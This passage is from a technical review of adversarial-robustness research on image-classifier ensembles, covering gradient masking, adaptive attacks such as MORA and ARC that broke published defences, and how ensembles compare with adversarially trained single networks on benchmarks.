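They also suspect that penalties on the input gradient cause imbalance, which makes it a concern for TRS. The published APGD result for TRS doesn't show whether it has this problem, because that attack used the cross-entropy loss, and on imbalanced models, attacking cross-entropy worked about as well as attacking −z_y alone. The full AutoAttack suite is a better check. On the 17 defences, it came within half a point of an ensemble attack built around margin decomposition, so imbalance mainly distorts evaluations that rely on PGD or a similar single attack.

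### The usual warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five observations that suggest an attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative attacks | An iterative attack can correct its direction after each step, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker has all the same information and more |
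| Unbounded attacks don't always succeed | An attacker who can change the image without limit can replace it with another one |
| Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | Useful gradients should guide an attack better than chance |
| A larger budget doesn't increase success | A larger budget still permits every change that a smaller one did |

Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second sign in its original evaluation. The model had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

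Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the error-correcting ensemble reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could get more than about 10% right with ten equally common classes. The ensemble's designers had cited the same results as evidence against gradient masking because accuracy fell quickly as the budget grew. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same warning sign in a ResNet-20, which kept 16% accuracy against one iterative attack at ε = 255/255, where the attacker can choose any image. The researchers diagnosed masking and refined APGD to overcome it.

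These signs show that an attack is weak, but masking isn't always the cause. EDLCM showed the first sign, for example, but a badly chosen step size could explain that. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that most such tests also give only a yes or no. The paper treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it.

### Passing the checklist proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) presented parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside the network and learns how strong the noise should be. Its original evaluation had shown none of the five signs.

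They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked it with ten-step PGD at 4/255. The noise seemed to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged each gradient over 25 runs (EOT), accuracy dropped to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Every variant they tried lost its advantage in this way. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but note that the checklist may still miss some cases.

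EOT can't expose imbalanced gradients in a model that uses no randomness. Ma and colleagues ran all five checks on four defences badly affected by imbalanced gradients and found no clear sign of a problem. PGD beat FGSM and the black-box attacks, unbounded attacks always succeeded, and 100,000 random samples per image found no adversarial examples. Yet margin decomposition brought each defence's robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy under PGD.

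### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

Instead of looking for symptoms, an evaluator can test whether an attack finds adversarial examples that are known to exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this by altering the defended model slightly for each test image:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last.
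2. Create random variants of the image, some well inside the perturbation budget and at least one exactly at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original image and the inner variants in one class and the edge variants in another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the altered model, starting from the original image.

Each edge variant is an adversarial example for the altered model, so an attack that finds none is inadequate. The evaluator also tries random points, about as many as the attack tried. If the random points succeed almost as often as the attack, the test is too easy for the evaluator to learn much about the attack.

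Zimmermann and colleagues set a pass mark of 95% and applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that stronger attacks could break. Eleven of the evaluations failed. In one, the attack found planted examples only 4% of the time because a programming error let the model's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the error and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the test score to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

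The two misses show why passing the test isn't sufficient. The evaluation of EMPIR passed because its attack worked properly, but the evaluators used the attack incorrectly. They pushed images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, which sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not detect this because its altered models make no mistakes on the original images. In the other case, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers couldn't make the test harder.

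The test can also handle ensembles. For the error-correcting defence, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the original outputs with a set of newly trained two-class outputs. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluation of the CrossMax defence, the evaluation found only 60% of the planted examples.

A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues chained several attack stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations grew to as much as ten times the permitted size. For the corrected version, they saved the final images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence and data.

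## Did ensemble defences survive attacks designed against them?

Most ensemble defences did not survive. Between 2017 and 2024, researchers designed attacks against about a dozen of them, and each was less robust than in its first evaluation. Several fell to nearly 0% accuracy under attack. The few that stayed fairly robust near the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 all contained members trained on adversarial examples.

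### Do weak defences add up?

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. They attacked three combinations, using the correctly classified images from a random sample of 100. They measured the average ℓ2 distance they had to move an image to fool the defence, rather than accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit.

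Feature squeezing runs a network on the original image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colour levels and one smoothed by a median filter. If the outputs disagree too much, the system rejects the image as adversarial. Its designers reported 99.74% detection accuracy, but only against attackers who did not know about the detector. He and colleagues evaded the detector on every image by attacking the original and the smoothed copy together, following the gradients of both. Reducing the colour levels destroys the gradient, so for that copy they just checked whether each candidate image worked.

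| Average distance needed | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Smoothing alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, evading the full detector required a change 23% larger than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it required a smaller change, with a distance of 0.601 compared with 0.945. This is unexpected, because an image that evades the full detector should nearly always be misclassified after colour reduction too. The attack on colour reduction alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked, so 0.945 overstates how well that component works. A distance of 0.601 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by less than 3 levels out of 255.

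The specialists+1 ensemble is more like the diverse ensembles that came later. For MNIST, it has one network that recognises all ten digits and 20 specialists that each recognise only some of them. Its designers assumed that an attacker could not fool the generalist and every relevant specialist at once, so an adversarial example would produce a low-confidence answer that the system could reject. They had tested this with attacks that were not designed against the ensemble. To attack the whole ensemble, He and colleagues minimised the summed losses of all the networks able to output the digit they wanted. They got confident, unanimous wrong answers on every image, at an average distance of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for fooling one ordinary network with similar confidence.

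They also built their own ensemble from three unrelated detectors, which rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The attack treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class to avoid, whose score was set by the detector that most strongly indicated an attack. The distance required for a successful attack rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still less than one intensity level per pixel value. The detectors may have added so little protection because they overlapped. Examples made to evade either of the two stronger detectors also evaded the weakest more than 90% of the time and the other strong one about half the time.

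### Diverse members under longer attacks

Three years later, Tramèr and colleagues included three ensembles among the thirteen defences they broke. One was ADP, which trains the ensemble's members to spread their probability over different wrong classes. Its designers had reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01.

Two of the published results looked wrong. At ε = 0.02, ADP had beaten a leading adversarially trained network, 30.4% to 27.8%, without training on adversarial examples. BIM had also lowered accuracy more than PGD, although the two attacks differ only in where they start. The EDLCM results show the same oddity. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attacks had stopped too early, so they took the released weights and improved the attack in stages.

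| Attack on ADP, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, ten steps of ε/10 | 48% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5% |
| The same attack repeated on the surviving images | 0% |

Brendel and Bethge's attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then follows the decision boundary towards the original until the change fits the budget. It succeeded on the remaining images, where PGD had got stuck. But ordinary PGD had already removed 41 of the 48 points without using anything specific to ADP.

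Yang and colleagues retrained ADP for their DVERGE experiments. At ε = 0.02, an eight-member ADP ensemble kept 4.9% accuracy under a 50-step white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred attacks, so the ensemble's gradients were still misleading the white-box attack.

EMPIR takes a majority vote of three networks. One uses full numerical precision, and the other two round their activations to 2 bits and their weights to 4 or 2 bits. In its original evaluation, EMPIR had 13.5% accuracy against 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1, more than three times the usual budget. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on the average of the three networks' probabilities. Accuracy fell to 1.5% at ε = 0.031, so the true accuracy at ε = 0.1 was at most 1.5%, about a ninth of the reported figure. They had tried this attack first only because it was simple, and had expected to need a better one because the average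 does not match EMPIR's voting rule.

The error-correcting ensemble, in which each member predicts one digit of a code for the class, had a reported accuracy of 57% under attack at ε = 0.031. An attack that removed the unstable logarithms from the gradient calculation and used a margin-based loss reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts per class, reduced it to below 5%.

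Another way to make an ensemble diverse is to transform the images differently for each member. One such defence trains up to 72 networks, each on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation, compression or blurring. In its published evaluation, the defence had withstood even attackers with full knowledge of the ensemble. In *Where Does the Robustness Come from?*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2020) separated the transformations that an attacker can undo, such as rotations, shifts and flips, from those that lose information.

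With reversible transformations, adversarial examples for one network fooled another about 60% of the time, which made possible an attack that needed very little computation. Liao and colleagues used 100 images to find the member whose adversarial examples transferred best, then attacked only that member. With PGD, this reduced the whole ensemble's accuracy to 32.6% on average. Some other attacks did more damage when they combined changes computed against all the members. DeepFool, for example, did little harm when aimed at one member but cut accuracy to around 20% when aimed at all of them.

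Ensembles built on irreversible transformations kept around 50% accuracy under PGD, and adding more members made little difference. Liao and colleagues concluded that the limited robustness came from the transformations, not the number of models. Even this robustness may be overstated, because they could not carry a perturbation back through an irreversible transformation and so tested these ensembles only with transferred attacks. Using a smooth approximation of the transformation, as in BPDA, might have allowed a stronger attack.

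### Answering with a random member

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed an ensemble of two networks that answers each query with one of them, chosen at random. The first network is adversarially trained. The second learns from adversarial examples made against the first, so it resists attacks that the first does not. They proved that a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one, and reported an improvement of around 15 points over ordinary adversarial training.

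Two papers in 2022 overturned that result. Because PGD on the expected loss can miss changes that would fool a single member, Dbouk and Shanbhag replaced it with ARC (attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers), which deals with the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that the ensemble uses most often, and estimate the direction and distance to its nearest decision boundary.
2. Tilt the current perturbation in that direction, far enough to cross the boundary if the step size allows it.
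3. Keep the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen.
4. Go on to the next member, then repeat the whole cycle from the new image.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for ensembles of two-class linear classifiers, this procedure finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, provided every member classifies the original input correctly. On neural networks, ARC relies on linear approximations, but it still worked much better than PGD. The results below use a perturbation budget of 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

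| Dataset and network | One adversarially trained network | Random pair, PGD on expected loss | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every row, the pair does worse than its first network would do alone. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the pair used each network, robustness under ARC was highest when the pair always used the first.

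Simple arithmetic could have shown that the original accuracy figure of 61% was too high. The pair used its first network about 90% of the time. An attack on that network alone cuts its accuracy to 45.7%, so even if the other network got every image right, the pair would score only 0.9 × 45.7 + 0.1 × 100, or about 51%. The attack behind the 61% figure was therefore weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

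Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, observed this when they rebuilt the defence with a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. Adversarial examples computed on the first network left the pair with 54.6% accuracy, while the original attack on both networks left 60.7%. They attributed the original attack's weakness to its averaging of the networks' raw scores, whereas the defence picks one network's answer at random. A network with large scores can dominate the average even if the defence rarely uses it. An attack that averaged probabilities instead lowered accuracy to 37.4%, below the 45.1% that the same network reached with ordinary adversarial training.

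Dbouk and Shanbhag say that the original attack averaged losses, which differs from the other paper's description. Both papers conclude that the attack maximised a quantity that did not track how often the randomised ensemble was wrong.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also built a random ensemble from three released DVERGE networks. Each network kept about 87% accuracy on attacks aimed at another member but failed completely on attacks aimed at itself. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the ensemble had 43.4% accuracy against PGD on the expected loss, about as robust as one adversarially trained ResNet-20. Its accuracy against ARC was 14.9%, so on average about 2.55 of the three networks misclassified each image, despite the low transfer between them.

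### Reweighing the members

The most informative results for low-curvature ensembles come from MORA, a model-reweighing attack that Yu and colleagues published in 2022. They tested it on ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS, which normally average their members' probabilities. Standard attacks treat such an ensemble as one large network. Yu and colleagues explain that this fails when confident members flatten the gradient, or when the members' gradients partly cancel because they were trained to differ.

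MORA gives each member a weight according to how much the ensemble's lead for the correct class would shrink if that member's own lead shrank slightly. For averaged probabilities and M members, the weight is

$$w_m = \frac{1}{M}\, p_{\text{wrong}} \left(1 + p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

where p_right is the member's probability for the correct class and p_wrong is its highest probability for any other class. A member that is already wrong gets a weight of zero. The attack adds up the members' raw scores using these weights, divides the total by its own lead so that its scale no longer matters, and blends it with the ensemble's ordinary output.

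In the earlier example of a three-member ensemble, two members are 99.9999% confident and the third is 70% confident, and PGD keeps attacking the third even after fooling it. With two classes, MORA's weights are about 0.0000007, 0.0000007 and 0.14, so it also starts with the third member. Once that member is wrong, MORA drops it from the weighted total, leaving only the two confident members, and dividing by the lead cancels their tiny weights. The attack then has a usable gradient against these two members, which keep the ensemble's prediction correct.

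The rest of MORA comes from earlier attacks. It uses momentum and a step size that falls smoothly from 2ε to zero, and the full version also aims at each wrong class in turn. It needs at most 1,400 iterations per image, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack. These are the results for ensembles of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, averaging probabilities:

| Defence | Members | First reported or reproduced | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack | MORA |
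|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 29.1% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| ADP | 8 | 20.2% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 1.3% |
| GAL | 3 | 19.5% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| GAL | 5 | 41.4% | 37.6% | 23.9% | 16.1% |
| GAL | 8 | 56.3% | 53.4% | 37.5% | 27.4% |
| DVERGE | 3 | 47.4% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| DVERGE | 5 | 55.7% | 54.6% | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| DVERGE | 8 | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| TRS | 3 | 19.7% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
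| TRS | 8 | 23.6% | 18.0% | 16.5% | 15.6% |

Some of the drops look too large because their starting figures are too high. The 50-step attack in the DVERGE experiments had already reduced accuracy to 40.0%, 48.9% and 57.9% for DVERGE with three, five and eight members. MORA lowered those figures by about 15, 9 and 2 points. For GAL with eight members, the earlier figure was 37.0%, so MORA lowered accuracy by about 10 points rather than 29.

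Even so, AutoAttack, the standard test, gives a poor estimate of robustness for ensembles trained to have different gradients. Compared with MORA, it overestimated the robust accuracy of the eight-member GAL ensemble by 10 points and the five-member one by almost 8, although it used more than three times as many iterations. Its estimates are good for the strongest defences on the public leaderboard. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) combined as many as 17 attacks and lowered the scores of top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences by less than one point relative to AutoAttack.

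The TRS rows are harder to interpret because Yu and colleagues could not obtain the original weights and retrained TRS using its official code. Their three-member ensemble classified only 70.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.7% in *TRS*, and its accuracy under plain PGD was 14.0%, compared with the original 50.5%. Most of the difference between the published TRS result and MORA's 7.6% therefore comes from the retrained model rather than the attack. The fair comparison is between attacks on the same weights, where MORA's 7.6% is about half the accuracy PGD left and less than one point below what AutoAttack left. How the original TRS ensemble would perform under MORA remains unknown. The replication adds to the evidence that other groups struggle to reproduce TRS's robustness.

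All these figures are for perturbations less than a third of the usual size. Yu and colleagues report that most of the ensembles had robust accuracy at or near 0% at ε = 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and at ε = 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

### How many members must an attacker fool?

Yu and colleagues found that an attack can defeat a diverse ensemble by fooling fewer than half its members, although designers often assume it must fool at least half. They counted how many members were still right when the ensemble failed. In ensembles of eight, fooling three members was often enough if the ensemble averaged probabilities, and fooling two could be enough if it averaged raw scores.

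Voting was the weakest way to combine the members' outputs for GAL, DVERGE and TRS, even though it forces the attacker to fool half the members. MORA attacks voting by replacing each vote with a steep but smooth function of the member's scores. The table gives accuracy under MORA at ε = 0.01 for the eight-member ensembles.

| Defence | Average of probabilities | Majority vote | Average of raw scores |
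|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| GAL | 27.4% | 20.2% | 30.7% |
| DVERGE | 55.6% | 46.1% | 60.5% |
| TRS | 15.6% | 10.7% | 18.2% |

The number of members an attacker must fool is evidently a poor guide to how much the attacker must change the input. A voting ensemble fails once enough members are wrong, even if only barely. If the ensemble averages raw scores instead, a member that is still right by a wide margin can outweigh several that are slightly wrong, which seems to have helped the defender more often than it hurt.

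Averaging raw scores also made the ensembles easier to evaluate. AutoAttack came within one point of MORA on every ensemble that used this rule, and ordinary PGD came within about 1.2 points on DVERGE. So part of the robustness measured with standard attacks under the other rules came from the way the ensemble combined its outputs. Switching to raw scores makes the ensemble slightly more robust in most of these cases, and makes its published robustness less likely to fall sharply under a stronger attack.

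### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed *Ensemble everything everywhere*, a defence that seemed to avoid many of these problems. It needs only one network, and uses a sorting rule called CrossMax to combine the scores of classifiers attached to that network's layers. They claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, and higher figures with it. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 90%. If these claims had held up, the defence would have been about as robust as the best adversarially trained models, with far less computation needed for training.

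Fort and Lakshminarayanan had better evidence than most. They used AutoAttack and showed that an unlimited attack starting from a blank image and aiming for "cat" produced recognisable cat features. The same happens with adversarially trained networks, while attacks on ordinary networks usually produce what looks like noise. This suggested that the gradients were meaningful and that attacks were following them successfully.

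Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind the margin-boosting paper) found that the gradients were misleading at the scale of the allowed perturbations. They trained the defence with its released code, plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, though a large dip remained, and averaging over many random choices revealed a broad slope that an attack could follow. Recognisable features in an unlimited attack show that the gradients are useful over long distances, but an attack limited to 8/255 may still fail to follow them.

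Their adaptive attack combined the plain-average substitute for CrossMax with other existing techniques.

| Attack at 8/255, each row adding to the one above from PGD on | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random choices (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
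| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its larger number of steps helped it cope with the noise. The final attack took up to 400 steps and averaged up to 100 gradients at each, so a single image could require 40,000 gradient calculations. A quick evaluation of a heavily randomised defence can therefore miss many successful attacks, even when the evaluator knows all the right techniques.

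Schlarmann, Croce and Hein evaluated the defence separately with APGD. They also removed CrossMax and averaged over the randomness, but started the attack with three times the permitted perturbation and gradually reduced it to the limit. Robust accuracy fell to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Taking the better of the two groups' attacks lowered it further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

Each figure is based on 100 test images. For an accuracy of 11%, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 5% to 17%, so the exact value is uncertain, but sampling error can't explain the drop from 62%. The agreement between two separately built attacks also supports the result, because the first version of the critique contained the bug that let perturbations exceed the limit. Fort, the defence's author, found the bug, and the corrected attack still broke most of the defence.

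A network with ordinary training would score about 0% at this budget, so the defence seems to provide a little robustness. The original 2017 form of adversarial training provides about four times as much on CIFAR-10. The larger and adversarially trained versions of the defence were never released, so outsiders have not tested their claimed accuracy.

### Which ensembles kept their robustness?

The clearest common feature of the ensembles that survived is training on adversarial examples. DVERGE trains each member on adversarial examples made against the others, and with eight members it kept 55.6% accuracy at ε = 0.01 under MORA. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a three-member DVERGE ensemble whose members also had ordinary adversarial training kept 42.7% at ε = 0.03, only 2.4 points below the starting figure. Pinot's random pair kept 40.7% at 8/255 because its first member was adversarially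 trained.

GAL is a partial exception. Without adversarial training, an ensemble of eight members kept 27.4% accuracy under a strong attack at ε = 0.01. That is real robustness, but only to small perturbations, and it almost disappeared with three members.

*CARE* (2024) found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where an attacker has to alter an input, such as a program, without breaking it. Adaptive attacks easily defeated simple ensembles. An ensemble that combined adversarial training with a search for the most robust member weights withstood them, although the same researchers designed both that defence and the attacks on it.

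### Can researchers automate the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. The MORA experiments provide a limited test of this view because they include Composite Adversarial Attacks, which uses a genetic algorithm to search for the best sequence of existing attacks against each model.

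The search matched MORA against eight ADP members that vote, where both left 1.7% accuracy and AutoAttack left 9.2%. It was weaker than MORA against eight GAL members that average their probabilities, leaving 35.3% compared with 27.4%. Against five DVERGE members it was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 46.7% compared with 43.3%. A search over known attacks can save a researcher from tuning them by hand, but it cannot add a new component such as MORA's member weights, nor can it detect and remove CrossMax, which blocks the gradient.

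In principle, an AI agent that reads a defence's code and writes its own attack would not have this limitation. None of the evaluations described here used one, so they don't show how much of the work such agents can now do. Agents may be well suited to it, since according to Zhang and colleagues, breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas, mainly the patience to apply known techniques rigorously until something works.

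### The missing test of EDLCM

None of these adaptive evaluations included EDLCM. MORA appeared more than a year before EDLCM, and Zhao's group tested EDLCM only with standard attacks. Anyone with trained weights could easily run MORA on it, since EDLCM averages its members' probabilities, as the ensembles in the MORA tests did.

TRS is the closest precedent for EDLCM. MORA did only about one point better than AutoAttack on the retrained TRS ensembles, so a reweighing attack may gain less when members have smoother losses. This is some reason to expect EDLCM's results at ε = 0.01 to drop only modestly under MORA. But the evidence for EDLCM comes from APGD rather than the full AutoAttack suite, and its diversity term rewards members for curving in opposite directions. This can make their gradients cancel, a problem MORA was designed to exploit.

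## What robustness remains when members are adversarially trained or certified?

The ensembles that stayed robust near the usual perturbation budget contained adversarially trained members, so the fair comparison is with single adversarially trained networks. The best of these networks now have far higher robust accuracy than any ensemble trained for diversity. Adding ensemble methods to adversarial training has mostly raised robust accuracy by a few percentage points, and researchers have rarely checked whether using one larger network would raise it as much.

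### The scores to beat

RobustBench ranks 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy reported for each at a perturbation limit of 8/255. In April 2026 the leader was a single WideResNet-94-16, a 94-layer network with 16 times the usual number of channels. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Mądry's original adversarially trained network scores 44.04%, and CURE scores 38.50%.

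Most of the progress since then has come from scale. The leading network trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10's 50,000. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits extra images for the CIFAR-10 records and larger models for the gains on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists ImageNet AutoAttack accuracies of 62.3% for Swin-L and 60.1% for ConvNeXt-L, two single networks with nearly 200 million weights each. Those figures come from 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is about three points either way. The 30 ImageNet models surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) average 46.69%.

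MeanSparse reaches a higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 75.28% under AutoAttack, by adding an operator to the leading network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. But when an attacker uses APGD with a smooth approximation of the operator (BPDA), accuracy falls to 73.10%, below that of the network without the operator. Bunzel calls MeanSparse the most robust model based on the AutoAttack figure.

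*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports even higher robust accuracy for a randomised defence, 76.63% at 8/255 under a version of AutoAttack that averages each gradient over 20 runs. The leaderboard would not accept this defence, because Croce and colleagues exclude models with random outputs, gradients that are mostly zero, or an optimisation loop. Twenty runs may also be too few, since *Ensemble everything everywhere* looked similarly strong until attackers averaged up to 100 gradients per step.

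None of the five highest-ranked entries is an ensemble. MixedNUTS, in sixth place, combines an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 with an ordinary ResNet-152 and has 69.71% robust accuracy and 95.19% clean accuracy. The fifth-place entry, a single WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same number of synthetic images (50 million), has 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. Adding a second network therefore seems to raise clean accuracy by about two points and lower robust accuracy by about one. The other ensemble in the top ten shows a similar tradeoff, with 68.06% robust accuracy and 95.23% clean accuracy.

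That can be a worthwhile trade-off, since adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy a lot. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel could match to an ordinary network of the same architecture, clean accuracy fell by an average of 7.9 points. The two mixed ensembles have the highest clean accuracies of all 98 defended models. But the members of each differ because only one is robust, which is not the kind of diversity that ADP, TRS or EDLCM trains for.

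### Distributing the ensemble's adversarial examples

*Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) introduces interactive global adversarial training (iGAT), a way to improve an existing ensemble. The paper starts with a theorem about why two networks might do better than one, in which curvature has an unexpected role.

A flatter model has more trouble separating two similar images from different classes, because its output cannot change quickly between them. Deng and Mu call two such images an ambiguous pair. They bound the curvature of each network's loss and count two images as ambiguous if they lie within a distance that grows as the bound shrinks, so flatter models have more ambiguous pairs. They prove that combining two networks, either by averaging them or by taking the higher of their scores for each class, gives a lower expected error on these pairs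 than using one. The main condition is that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, each network classifies one image of a pair correctly with a high enough score and makes only a mild mistake on the other.

In this theorem, the ensemble corrects a side effect of low curvature. The theorem counts errors on the pairs themselves, with no attacker searching for the worst change, and it does not show that low curvature makes an ensemble harder to attack. It compares an ensemble of two simple fully connected networks with a single network of the same kind, which has half as many weights.

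The training method is easier to apply than the theorem. iGAT starts from trained members and fine-tunes them as follows:

1. Run PGD against the whole ensemble to make adversarial examples.
2. For each example, rank the members by the probability they give to the correct class.
3. Pick one member at random to train on the example, with each rank twice as likely as the next. In an ensemble of eight, the best member gets it 50.2% of the time and the worst 0.4%.
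4. When the ensemble is wrong, also penalise the highest probability that any member gives to any class.

The third step lets members specialise in examples they already handle fairly well. The fourth is meant to restrain the worst member, but the formula as written includes the correct class, so it can also penalise a member for being confidently right.

Deng and Mu applied iGAT to four ensemble methods, each with eight ResNet-20s. SoE (synergy of experts) selects the most confident member for each image, and CLDL (conditional label dependency learning) compares predictions and gradients. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 when the ensemble averages its members' outputs.

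| Method | CIFAR-10, original | With iGAT | CIFAR-100, original | With iGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 35.5% | 40.4% | 17.4% | 17.9% |
| DVERGE | 39.2% | 39.5% | 17.3% | 18.6% |
| SoE | 32.7% | 34.5% | 15.9% | 16.2% |
| CLDL | 37.0% | 37.1% | 15.5% | 14.4% |

Plain ADP had fallen to 0% at less than a third of this budget, so the ADP ensemble here had almost certainly been adversarially trained already. The advertised improvement of "up to 17%" is relative and refers to ADP's rise from 39.63% to 46.27% under 20-step PGD, a gain of 6.6 points. Under AutoAttack, the gain is 4.8 points for ADP and at most 0.3 points for DVERGE and CLDL on CIFAR-10.

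With ADP, accuracy under PGD was 42.6% when examples were assigned to members at random and 41.3% when they were assigned to the worst-ranked members. The ranking rule therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement. Deng and Mu's main results don't compare the ensemble with a single network of the same total size or one trained for the same time.

### Boosting the margin

Zhang and colleagues, who also broke Pinot's random pair, built an ensemble one member at a time. Their method, MRBoost, adapts boosting, a standard technique that trains each new model to focus on the earlier models' mistakes. MRBoost is designed to increase the ensemble's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, under the worst permitted change to each image.

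Zhang and colleagues prove that fragile members can form a robust ensemble under one condition. For any weighted collection of training images, permitted changes and wrong classes, some available model must do slightly better than chance. A weighted vote among the models can then resist every permitted change to every training image, even if no single model resists all the changes to any one image. An earlier boosting theory did require single models to resist all the changes to an image. Zhang and colleagues also prove that their own condition is the weakest possible.

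However, the theorem is only informative for ensembles with a very large number of members. It bounds how far the margin after T rounds can fall short of the best possible margin, and this bound shrinks only as 1/√T. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the bound takes about 650 million rounds to fall to 1. A margin measured in votes can never exceed 1, so with fewer rounds the theorem cannot guarantee a positive margin. The theorem is evidence that robust votes of this kind can exist, but it does not explain the results of a five-member ensemble.

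In practice, MRBoost starts each new network from its predecessor's weights and trains it on adversarial examples made against the ensemble so far, including the new network. It also adds a term to the cross-entropy loss that lowers the scores of wrong classes. The CIFAR-10 results below are for 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary adversarial training | 82.1% | 51.0% |
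| Five ResNet-18s trained jointly | 82.6% | 51.7% |
| One ResNet-152 | 82.7% | 52.3% |
| MRBoost, first ResNet-18 only | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| MRBoost, five ResNet-18s | 86.2% | 54.4% |

This comparison is rare in that the models are nearly equal in size: the ResNet-152 has slightly more weights than the five ResNet-18s together. The boosted ensemble beats the ResNet-152 by 2.1 points under attack and by 3.5 points on clean images. The jointly trained ensemble does worse than the ResNet-152, so having five members is not enough to beat a single network of similar size.

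Part of the 2.1-point difference probably comes from the new loss, which added 0.9 points to a single ResNet-18. The larger models in the comparison were apparently trained without it. The attack is also too weak to establish a difference this small. Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on single networks but report no AutoAttack result for the boosted ensemble in their main experiments. For one of those networks, accuracy fell from 61.8% under PGD to 44.2% under AutoAttack.

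### Training on disagreement

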